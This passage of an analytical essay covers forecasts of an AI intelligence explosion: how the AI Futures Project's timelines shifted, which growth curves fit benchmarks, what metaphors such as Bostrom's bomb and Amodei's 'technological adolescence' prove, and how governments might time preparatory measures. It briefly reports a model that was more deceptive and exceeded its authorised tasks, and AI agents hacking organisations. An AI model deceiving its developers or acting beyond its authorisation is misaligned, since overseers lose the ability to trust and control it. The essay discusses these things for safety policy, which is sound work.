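| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to their model, and no unusually fast progress |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A new model with smaller speedups before full automation |
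| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all authors) | Same | METR's report on Anthropic |

Kokotajlo had made large revisions before. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by the end of 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. He pushed it back to 2028 in February 2025, after Lifland and a colleague persuaded him that AI would still have to close several gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work.

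Forecast dates moved later in 2025 because of disappointing evidence as well as changes to the forecasting model. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that progress that year had not been unusually fast, and that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that pushed progress above the trend. Kokotajlo broadly agreed and moved his median to the end of 2029. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, in large part because it projected that AI would speed up research less before full automation.

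Several newspapers overstated how much later the new forecast was, because they compared the most likely year given in April 2025 with a median from the new model. Kokotajlo's own median moved by about two and a half years between then and January 2026.

By April, new models had led Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) to revise their forecasts again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave earlier dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now thought time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half.

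Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Tripling a time horizon takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. On a simple extrapolation, roughly a third of the eighteen-month shift in his forecast therefore came from this change of judgement rather than from faster measured progress.

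In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. They were still uncertain about when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

METR's report came less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the report's findings implied AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

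The surprise was in how much AI sped up research before full automation, which had also helped push the dates back the previous winter. When the authors graded *AI 2027* against events in 2025, this speedup lagged furthest behind the scenario. A discussion on Second Thoughts notes that AI was then speeding up research by only 17% as much as predicted, while events overall were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By November 2026, the estimated speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. The authors considered several explanations for their model's error but could not settle on one.

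A result that someone gave a 4% chance is serious evidence against the model, but it doesn't prove the model useless, since results that unlikely should happen about once in 25 times. The low end of METR's range, a total acceleration of 1.3 times, would also have been much less surprising. Some warning was available before METR reported. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had itself estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier.

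Kokotajlo and his co-authors deserve credit for publishing probabilities precise enough to count against them, and for moving their dates in both directions. But within 19 months, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and then earlier by roughly three. A date that can change so much so quickly is a poor basis for detailed plans, and it could move again. Naam thinks such forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. If he is right, the next revision should be towards later dates.

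### Which curve predicts best

Some of the uncertainty is about the shape of the trend. The same past scores can be read as steady growth, growth that speeds up gradually, or growth that becomes infinite at a definite date. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which of eight such curves made the best predictions. The curves included a straight line, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for older models), an exponential, and a hyperbola, which is the kind that becomes infinite.

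Epoch AI tested each curve on results it had not been fitted to, because a flexible curve can fit old data well just by bending to match it. It fitted each curve to only the early results and checked how well it predicted the later ones, then added one more result and repeated the process until it had used all the data. It mainly compared predictions for the next six months. Epoch AI also removed small parts of the data to see whether the curve that predicted best would change.

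For three of the four capability measures, separate lines for reasoning models and earlier models predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But for any one measure, several curves that bend upwards also performed well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration and was best predicted by a single straight line.

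This is better evidence than a line drawn through the points, but it cannot distinguish between very different futures. A hyperbola eventually becomes infinite and a pair of straight lines never does, yet the two may differ very little over the next six months. Fitting the winning pair of lines also requires knowing that reasoning models came along, and nobody extrapolating the older models' line in early 2024 could have predicted that break from the data. The three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, so other skills may not have sped up as much.

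### How small differences change the date

The growth equation, rate of improvement = k × A^p, shows why the shape matters so much. Suppose capability A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. If the exponent p is greater than 1, the solution is

A = (1 − (p − 1) × t)^(−1/(p − 1))

where t is the time in years. The expression in the outer brackets falls to zero when t reaches 1/(p − 1), and at that moment A becomes infinite.

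| p | A after six months | Years until A reaches 10 | Years until A reaches 1,000 | Years until A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.3 | 6.9 | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1.69 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2 |

After six months, the curves for p = 1.1 and p = 1.2 differ by less than 2%, far less than current benchmarks could reliably detect. Yet the curve for p = 1.2 reaches infinity in half the time. If k were half as large, every waiting time in the table would double.

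Real capability will not become infinite, so the last column is the least realistic. The nearer milestones are also much easier to date. Changing p from 1.1 to 1.2 moves the date of a tenfold improvement by less than three months, but that of a thousandfold improvement by more than a year. A forecaster who is slightly wrong about p could therefore predict next year's progress fairly accurately and still be far off about when progress becomes explosive.

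Nobody knows p to within 0.1. The averages Chan and colleagues used in their worked example imply that p is 1.39 once AI does all the research, while their less favourable example implies 0.73, a value at which growth never becomes explosive.

A forecast can also depend heavily on facts about the present. In August, Lifland and colleagues published a simple way to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies were then twice as fast with AI, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He thought full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speedup, so the gain had to grow from 1 to 19. That would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

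If the forecast starts from the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported, the date moves earlier, to around September 2027. If it starts from a speedup of 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date moves later, to spring 2030. People who disagree only about how useful AI is today could therefore have forecasts more than two and a half years apart.

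### Dates, ranges and warning signs

The trend on a familiar benchmark is usually a good guide to scores over the next year or so, although forecasts for 2025 and early 2026 were more often too low than too high. The effects of higher scores on the wider world are harder to predict, as the forecasts of revenue and public concern showed.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. An error in either judgement can change the forecast date of an explosion substantially.

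A range is more useful than a single date if readers note how much probability lies at each end. After METR's report, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people even in that community still expected the extreme risks within a few years rather than a few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who answered before METR's report, gave most of the probability to dates after 2039. Even allowing for the different milestones being forecast, these estimates are too far apart to average into one useful year. The evidence supports giving a substantial chance both to automated AI research in the next few years and to a much longer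 wait.

People can often name warning signs in advance. Participants in the study by Field and colleagues suggested AI that could complete 40-hour tasks, success in mathematics competitions, and tools that made AI researchers ten times as productive. One noted that if time horizons kept growing steadily, people could predict when they would reach 40 hours. By late 2026 there was at least some evidence for all three signs, but the longest time horizons were extrapolated and the tenfold productivity gain was reported by the researchers themselves. Signs like these also leave room for argument because, as another participant explained, the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it matches the explosion that people are worried about.

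Exact dates are much harder to support, although one official forecast can soon be checked. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and explains why its author doubted the forecast. In October 2026 the most important parts of training a model still depended on people.

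## What the metaphors of an unready civilisation prove

If nobody can reliably predict when an intelligence explosion will happen, the case for urgency has to rest more on the claim that humanity isn't ready for one, which can be made without a date. Writers have often made this claim with a metaphor. In the best-known example, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) compares people facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb".

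### The children and the bomb

The comparison combines several claims about AI.

| In the passage | The claim about AI |
|---|---|
| Small children are playing with a bomb | People's power has outgrown their maturity |
| They have little idea when it will go off, but can hear faint ticking | The explosion may be coming, at an unknown date |
| Each child can reach a separate trigger | Many groups could start it, and one careless group is enough |
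| There is no grown-up in sight | No higher authority can take the danger away |
| Running away would not help | People who had no part in building AI would suffer too |

Bostrom also states the main claim without a metaphor, writing that people are not ready for superintelligence and "will not be ready for a long time". A sensible child would put the bomb down, leave the room and fetch an adult. But Bostrom thinks there is almost no chance that all the children will do so, and he doesn't call for a halt. He recommends the determination of someone preparing for a difficult exam. He wants people to work out which actions would help, and to build a network of careful researchers and donors who could act on the answers.

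The passage is not a forecast. In the preface, Bostrom says his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being close, or on anyone being able to predict its date with any precision. Just after the bomb passage, he says the explosion might still be many decades away. When people quote the metaphor alone, it can easily sound like a countdown. It does so near the beginning of *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) profile of Bostrom for The New Yorker, which quotes the bomb and the ticking.

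The ticking also suggests a bomb with a timer, which goes off at a fixed moment whatever the children do, while the triggers suggest one that goes off when somebody presses it. AI is more like the bomb with a trigger, because the date of an intelligence explosion depends partly on how fast companies work. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, which may have moved that date by a few weeks. Either picture gives people a reason to prepare for the blast, but the trigger also gives them a reason to stop anyone from pressing it.

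A child also has no use for a bomb, whereas superintelligence might cure diseases. That is why Bostrom's later comparison with surgery leads to such different advice. Even in 2014, he wrote that the exam could realise people's dreams as well as destroy them.

### Owls, urns and aliens

Bostrom opens the same book with *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, in which the birds do want something useful. A flock decides to find an owl's egg and raise an owl that will help build nests and watch out for the cat. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. An elder called Pastus replies that taming sounds very difficult, so they should start by finding an egg. The flock flies off to look for one, while two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, afraid that the others will return with an egg before they have worked out how.

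The fable's advice is to learn how to control superintelligence before building it. The problem is clear without knowing the date, because taming an owl might take longer than finding an egg. But the sparrows who stay behind soon discover that Pastus was partly right, because taming is very hard to study without an owl. Twelve years later, Bostrom made a similar argument for getting the capability quickly and then pausing before using it widely. The fable therefore can't settle how much safety work has to come first.

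The metaphor of the sparrows and the owl also leaves out what Bostrom calls humanity's one advantage, which is that people build the AI. They can try to give it the values they want, while the sparrows have to accept the owl's nature.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to taking balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. He thinks people have avoided a black ball through luck rather than wisdom. As an example of one, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery.

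Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some capability will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Governments could prevent this by becoming much better at stopping individuals from doing harm and at cooperating with one another. In some cases, stopping individuals would require constant worldwide surveillance, perhaps before the dangerous technology exists. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He accepts that such surveillance has serious drawbacks but says almost nothing about them.

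The urn makes these drastic measures look more necessary than they may be, because the colour of each ball comes as a complete surprise. People often have some idea which technologies are dangerous, and can slow those down while speeding up protective ones. Bostrom admits that this strategy makes no sense with his original urn, and suggests that the balls could have textures that give clues to their colour. An invention can also make later ones safer, just as a century of medical progress has made new diseases less dangerous. Superintelligence fits the urn particularly badly, because people have been arguing about whether it would be dangerous since at least 1965.

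Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a rival view he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life but has come to take Bostrom's hypothesis seriously. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sand. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and would find the idea absurd until they had learned enough chemistry to start one that could consume everything in its path. The example shows that a civilisation could be vulnerable without suspecting it, but it provides no evidence about how likely that is on Earth, or about AI.

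Stuart Russell's example of aliens due to land in thirty years better shows the value of starting early. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether to slow down, because people could not postpone the aliens' arrival, whereas AI companies could take longer to build their systems.

Sceptics have used metaphors in the same way. *Superintelligence 29*, the last instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away. The comparison is a good one if the problem is that distant, but it gives no reason to believe that it is. One participant in the group pointed out that an overcrowded Mars would be easy to notice, whereas the moment when safety research became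 possible might be much less obvious and might come too late.

### Growing up

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a more hopeful comparison. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay of late January 2026, describes a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. A panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilisation, and she says she would ask how it survived its "technological adolescence". Amodei thinks humanity is entering a similar period with AI, and he doubts whether its social and political systems "possess the maturity" to use the power they are about to receive.

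An adolescent needs guidance and some limits until the dangerous years are over. Accordingly, in January Amodei recommended voluntary measures by companies and a few simple rules, with stronger rules to follow if the evidence of danger grew. Later that year, after AI agents had hacked several organisations, he called for a global slowdown. The metaphor of adolescence is compatible with either policy, so the change seems to have come from events.

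Comparing humanity to an adolescent is more reassuring than the evidence allows. Adolescents normally grow up with time, and parents know this because they have seen many others do it, but nobody has watched other civilisations develop powerful AI. Even an answer from the aliens in *Contact* would help only a little, because only a civilisation that had survived could give one. In the metaphor of a child with a bomb, the child may never reach adulthood and needs somebody to intervene.

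Amodei also calls this passage "inevitable". Unlike adolescence, which nobody can skip, training a more powerful model is a choice. He may be right that not everyone will stop, and he has argued elsewhere that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That argument needs support independent of the metaphor, particularly when it comes from the head of a company that is building the technology.

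His essay contains a more useful comparison. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in one country around 2027 and can take ten actions for every one anybody else takes. He considers what a national security adviser should worry about, from the newcomers' intentions to their effect on jobs. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since AI systems might be completely obedient or have very strange motives. It is still more useful because critics can dispute the number of geniuses, their speed, their motives and the date separately, which is much harder to do with a claim about humanity's maturity.

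Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) pictures humanity on a narrow, crumbling ledge on a cliff. Travellers should go carefully, but they can't stay on the ledge for ever, and there is safer ground ahead. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six and thought the main problem was a lack of wisdom rather than too much technology. Like the comparison with adolescence, his metaphor includes a prediction that the danger will pass.

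Comparisons with a growing person or a traveller also treat humanity as one individual. A teenager has good reason to be careful, because a reckless one suffers for it later. But humanity consists of many people, and those who take a risk with AI may not be the ones it harms. The philosopher William MacAskill asks readers to imagine living every human life, past and future, in order, so that caring about the future becomes self-interest. A review in The Philosopher points out that this is "only an allegory, not an argument".

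### Thorstad on the time of perils

"Time of perils" is Sagan's name for the dangerous period that a technological civilisation must survive. The claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level has become important in debates about priorities. *Charting the precipice* notes that some people use it to argue that reducing this risk is more cost-effective than any other global priority. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines what the argument requires.

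He starts by supposing that the danger never passes. Let r be the chance of extinction in each century, and count each future century of human life as equally valuable. The expected length of the future is then

(1 − r) / r centuries

which is 4 centuries if r is 20%, and 999 if r is 0.1%. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f centuries, whatever the value of r. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk. The larger reduction is more likely to save humanity, but it saves a shorter future because the same high risk returns every century.

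In this model, a high risk of extinction makes preventing it astronomically important only if the risk will fall soon and by a large amount. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
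|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad then asks why anyone should expect such a fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but he thinks they say too little about how this would happen or how it would reduce the risk. Ord hopes, for example, that humanity will become more united. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to act for everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. Thorstad argues that this could increase its concern by a factor of about twenty at most, which is far too little to produce the required drop in risk.

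That calculation leaves out an important way unity would help with AI. Countries and companies hurry partly because they fear one another, so with more trust they could slow down even if they cared no more about humanity than before. Thorstad's argument about patience is stronger. Governments can appoint commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they were.

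He finds a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner more promising. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the largest risks are supposed to come from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend their money in the best possible way. In practice each country would prefer others to pay for safety, and new safety technology can be dangerous too. For instance, a system for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards Earth.

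Spreading to other planets would help even less. It would protect humanity from natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. He thinks most of the danger comes from human activity.

This weakens the claim that humanity will outgrow the danger, but it does not show that the present danger is small. Thorstad grants a 20% risk for the sake of argument. Even in the last row of the table, reducing that risk by a tenth is worth ten years of human civilisation, which would justify considerable effort by ordinary standards.

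He also sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Bostrom thought a superintelligence that went well would remove many other existential risks. An intelligence explosion may also be a danger that humanity would need to survive only once, rather than every century. If both are true, the time of perils could be short, and Thorstad's general doubts would be much weaker. But the argument for this has to rest on what AI would do, since humanity's supposed adolescence is no evidence for it.

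Bostrom's doubts about wisdom also affect the case for delay. In his paper on the urn, he says people might want to postpone dangerous inventions if civilisation is becoming better at handling them. If it is not, waiting helps only if somebody uses the time, for example to test safeguards or write laws, or if there is some value in the danger simply coming later.

### How metaphors affect judgement

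These comparisons could be bad arguments and still matter, if they changed what people wanted governments to do. *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) tested for this kind of effect by giving people a short report about crime in an imaginary city. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city, and the other as a virus infecting it. People who read about a beast were more likely to suggest tougher policing, while those who read about a virus were more likely to suggest social reform. Most people thought the report's statistics had influenced them, although these were the same in both versions.

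The effect may not be reliable. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran similar experiments, including a version with no metaphor, and found that the wording made no clear difference to the policies people preferred. These studies are also only indirect evidence about AI. A better test would give people identical facts about AI, compare it to a bomb, an adolescent or a surgeon, and ask whether they wanted a ban, a few rules or faster development.

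People may also miss the point of a metaphor. One reader of Bostrom's book showed the sparrow fable to several acquaintances and told them the book's title. Most missed the intended message and were more likely to think the fable was about the futility of bending nature to human wishes. This very informal test suggests that the fable works best for people who already know the argument.

Warning people about a technology can even encourage them to build it. Nielsen thinks early warnings about AI inspired several people drawn to power to found what became the leading AI companies. He gives no detailed evidence, and the founders may have had other reasons. Bostrom finds a more deliberate version of this in Eric Drexler's writing on nanotechnology. The argument is that a technology is so dangerous that society needs a long time to prepare, but society will take it seriously only once a large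 research effort is under way, so people should start the research immediately. Bostrom doesn't endorse this reasoning, but it shows that people who agree about a danger can draw opposite conclusions about what to do.

### What "not ready" would mean

Anyone who calls humanity unready needs to say what being ready would involve. Bostrom compares the situation to an exam but does not say what would count as passing. Without a standard, the claim can never be wrong, because people could always be wiser or better prepared than they are.

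Nuclear weapons show how hard it is to judge a civilisation's readiness from results alone. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, and Bostrom partly credits international treaties with the fact that only nine states have them. That looks like some degree of maturity. But during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered a nuclear strike, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Civilisation's safety depended on one officer's judgement, so the record since 1945 may reflect luck rather than readiness.

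A reasonable minimum for readiness would be that people outside the companies could see an intelligence explosion beginning, that somebody had the authority to stop it, and that rivals would have to stop too. All of this would have to work faster than the explosion itself. A takeoff over ten years would leave time for ordinary legislation, but a takeoff over a few months would require working rules and inspectors beforehand. People can check these conditions by examining particular institutions, without deciding whether humanity is a child, an adolescent or an adult.

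### Readiness in late 2026

The United States did not meet this standard in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals show that some legislators have understood the problem, but companies did not have to comply with any of them because none had become law.

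The proposals also differ in how well they suit an intelligence explosion. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. AI could speed up research inside the company long before release, so the approval might come too late. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. This is much closer to what an intelligence explosion would require, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

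If Congress had passed that draft in early December, those measures would have begun in June 2028. That would be too late to govern the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project forecasts for 2027, but more than twenty years early if AGI arrives in 2050, the median date given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Claims about unreadiness therefore depend on forecasts more than they first appear to. People need at least a rough range of dates to say that a law will come too late, and not just that it does not exist.

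Outside evaluation had gone further than the law required, but Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and the leading companies planned to choose their own evaluators for future audits. Evaluators under such arrangements can find a problem but have no power to act on it.

OpenAI provided the best evidence that a company can hold back. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up the launch despite a very competitive market, so it did not behave like a child who presses every button within reach.

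But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company can also withdraw its own rules, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

Neither company could make its rivals wait. In his urn paper, Bostrom describes situations in which powerful competitors have strong reasons to go ahead despite a shared danger, and says extra caution by one of them may not help much. Governments and companies had not yet agreed on a way to slow down together.

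## What to do when the date is uncertain

Governments and companies have to decide how to prepare for an intelligence explosion without knowing whether it is one year away or thirty. The most likely date matters less to that decision than how long each protective measure takes to work and how likely the explosion is to happen around the time the measure would be ready.

### A measure that takes three years

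The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within two years, a 30% chance spread evenly over years two to five, and a 50% chance that it comes later or never. A government is considering a measure that would take three years to put in place, such as training inspectors and giving them legal powers.

If the government starts now, the measure will be ready at the end of year three. The chance of an explosion before then is 30% (20% plus a third of 30%), so the measure will be ready in time in 70% of cases. If the government starts in two years, the measure will be ready at the end of year five, and it will be in time in only 50% of cases.

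The difference of 20 percentage points is simply the chance that the explosion comes between the end of year three and the end of year five. If it comes earlier, the measure is too late even if the government starts now. If it comes later, the government can afford to wait two years. Forecasts with the same median can therefore give very different advice:

| Forecast | Ready if started now | Ready if started in two years | Gain from starting now |
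|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Certain to come in years five or six, with equal chances | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| Half the probability before year three, half after year five | 50% | 50% | None |

All three forecasts give a 50% chance of an explosion by the end of year five. By contrast, if every date in the original example moved a year later, the government would still gain 20 points by starting now. Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved by more than a year several times, and a government that planned this way would not have to revise its decision each time.

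The example assumes that nobody learns anything while waiting. If reliable signs appeared more than three years ahead, the government could wait for them. Companies can also take some measures almost immediately, such as a short pause in training. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

### When waiting wins

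Suppose having the measure ready prevents 100 units of harm. Starting now is then worth 20 units more than waiting, but the government has to pay for up to two extra years. Starting now is therefore better if the measure costs less than about 10 units a year, and waiting is better if it costs more. A reporting rule would probably cost much less than that, while a halt to all AI development could easily cost more if AI's benefits are large.

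Waiting can also lead to a better measure. *Radical Optionality* describes a dilemma for governments, which could stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules if they act too early, and lose the chance to govern the technology if they act too late. In the example, the later version would be ready in time in 50% of cases instead of 70%, so it would have to work at least 1.4 times as well to make up for the delay.

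A false alarm could also make people ignore the next warning. Suppose that would be a loss of 30 units, and there is a 50% chance that two more years would show the measure to be unnecessary. The expected loss from starting now is then 15 units. Subtracting this from the original 20 leaves 5 units to offset the burden of running the measure for two extra years, so waiting is better if that burden exceeds about 2.5 units a year.

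Governments can avoid much of this downside by preparing a measure without using it yet. IFP, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds now for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, it would have an incentive to move computing power and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. According to Fortune (2026), the July letter on pacing likewise called for tools that governments might never need to use.

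If preparation costs 1 unit a year and slowing down costs 15, the government should prepare now but slow down only when the evidence justifies it. This works only if somebody notices in time that a company has crossed the threshold.

### Which work to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked which work people should do early and which they should leave until a danger is close. His main reason for waiting was that people see distant problems poorly, which he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then discover that AI was not the greatest danger, that policy mattered more, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway.

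He gave four reasons for starting some work early:

- Course setting: if people are working on the wrong thing, they waste less effort by finding out sooner.
- Self-improvement: people and organisations can use new skills or influence for longer if they acquire them early.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting early on might bring in a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast could lose its values or collapse.
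- Serial depth: some research has to happen in stages, like building the floors of a skyscraper, and extra workers cannot fully make up for a late start.

Ord concluded that people should first build up flexible resources, such as money, skills and supporters, and do most of the specialised research later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done nearer the time, while work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. He allowed exceptions for early research that could show whether a risk was real or win the field academic respect.

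These rough guesses depended on a distant date. The survey Ord used had a median of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Someone who now expects automated AI research in 2027 should therefore reverse much of his advice. Recruitment that pays off over ten years would come too late, and today's models are probably similar enough to the dangerous ones for specialised research to be useful. Serial depth would also matter more. Ord was least sure about it because business examples suggested delays of a couple of years at most, but there may now be only a couple of years left.

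Someone who expects AGI in 2050 has more reason to follow the original advice. Ord returned to the question in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), where he argued that people should plan for the whole range of dates. He thinks this matters even more for a community than for one person, because a community can spread its work across several possibilities. In an interview summarised by Wiblin that August, he agreed that work aimed at an early date has advantages, such as being more concrete and more neglected, but he still recommended a balanced portfolio.

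### Plans that survive both dates

Zvi Mowshowitz says that a plan is bad if it assumes AI will not transform the world in 2027, and also bad if it assumes AI will do so and has no fallback if it takes longer. A researcher who put off all useful work until after a five-year degree would make the first mistake, and one who spent all their savings on a single year's campaign would make the second.

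A government could pass the test by combining measures with different lead times. In the example, the three-year measure comes too late in 30% of cases. If the early risk is spread evenly over the first two years, a measure that takes three months comes too late in only 2.5% of cases. The faster measure may protect people less well, but it covers most of the cases in which the three-year measure isn't ready. Powers with a fixed expiry date would help with the second half of the test, because a government could renew them if the danger came later than expected.

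Surviving an early date is the harder part of Mowshowitz's test. He has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. He concludes that people need more time, so he favours slowing down. Someone who thought 2027 very unlikely could accept the test and still put most of their effort into longer projects.

Reporting rules could help governments notice the start of an intelligence explosion if it is near, and would improve forecasts if it is far off. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they decide to give AI systems a larger role in research, how they supervise those systems, and what goes wrong. Existing rules either do not cover AI that companies use internally or do not specify what companies must measure. The new rules would apply mainly to the companies whose AI is best at AI research.

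Independent checks would help, because a company's own report can be misleading. According to KSL, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and found that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Readers who relied on the public report would have had less warning than Anthropic's private data could have given them.

Chan and colleagues also suggest emergency plans, war games, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. These suit an uncertain date because they cost relatively little until somebody uses them. But Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favourite. Someone also has to design safeguards against this abuse before an emergency begins.

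### What people cannot leave to later AI

One reason to wait is that more capable AI might do the work better. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept this for some problems, because they think an aligned superintelligence could solve many of them. But some problems will arrive before it does, and some solutions will be possible only before an explosion. For example, countries may sign an agreement to share power while they are unsure who will lead, but a country that has already won has little reason to sign.

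They expect AI to produce about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To show how hard this would be for institutions, they imagine the past century happening ten times faster. The Second World War would last about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he believed they would have chosen a much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

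The comparison understates one difficulty, which is that an intelligence explosion would speed up technology but not people. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it would be more like living through the century while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. The comparison also assumes that technology as a whole would speed up about tenfold. People who expect slow experiments and adoption dispute this.

They recommend six kinds of preparation:

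- spreading data centres, chip production and access to advanced AI among several democratic countries and many users, so that no one group can take control;
- making it more likely that the politicians and company leaders with most power over AI are competent and accountable;
- building AI tools that help people negotiate, find reliable information and make decisions;
- removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI;
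- starting to design institutions for new subjects, such as the rights of digital minds and property in space;
- helping people understand the problem, so that they need less time to learn about it in an emergency.

Several of these measures, such as better decision-making tools, would help even if the explosion never came. Spreading chip production would probably take many years. In Ord's terms, raising awareness is growth and building better institutions is self-improvement. Rules for property in space seem most vulnerable to nearsightedness, because nobody knows who will be able to claim what. A short agreement not to make irreversible claims would be easier to defend now than a full legal code.

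### Pacing the frontier

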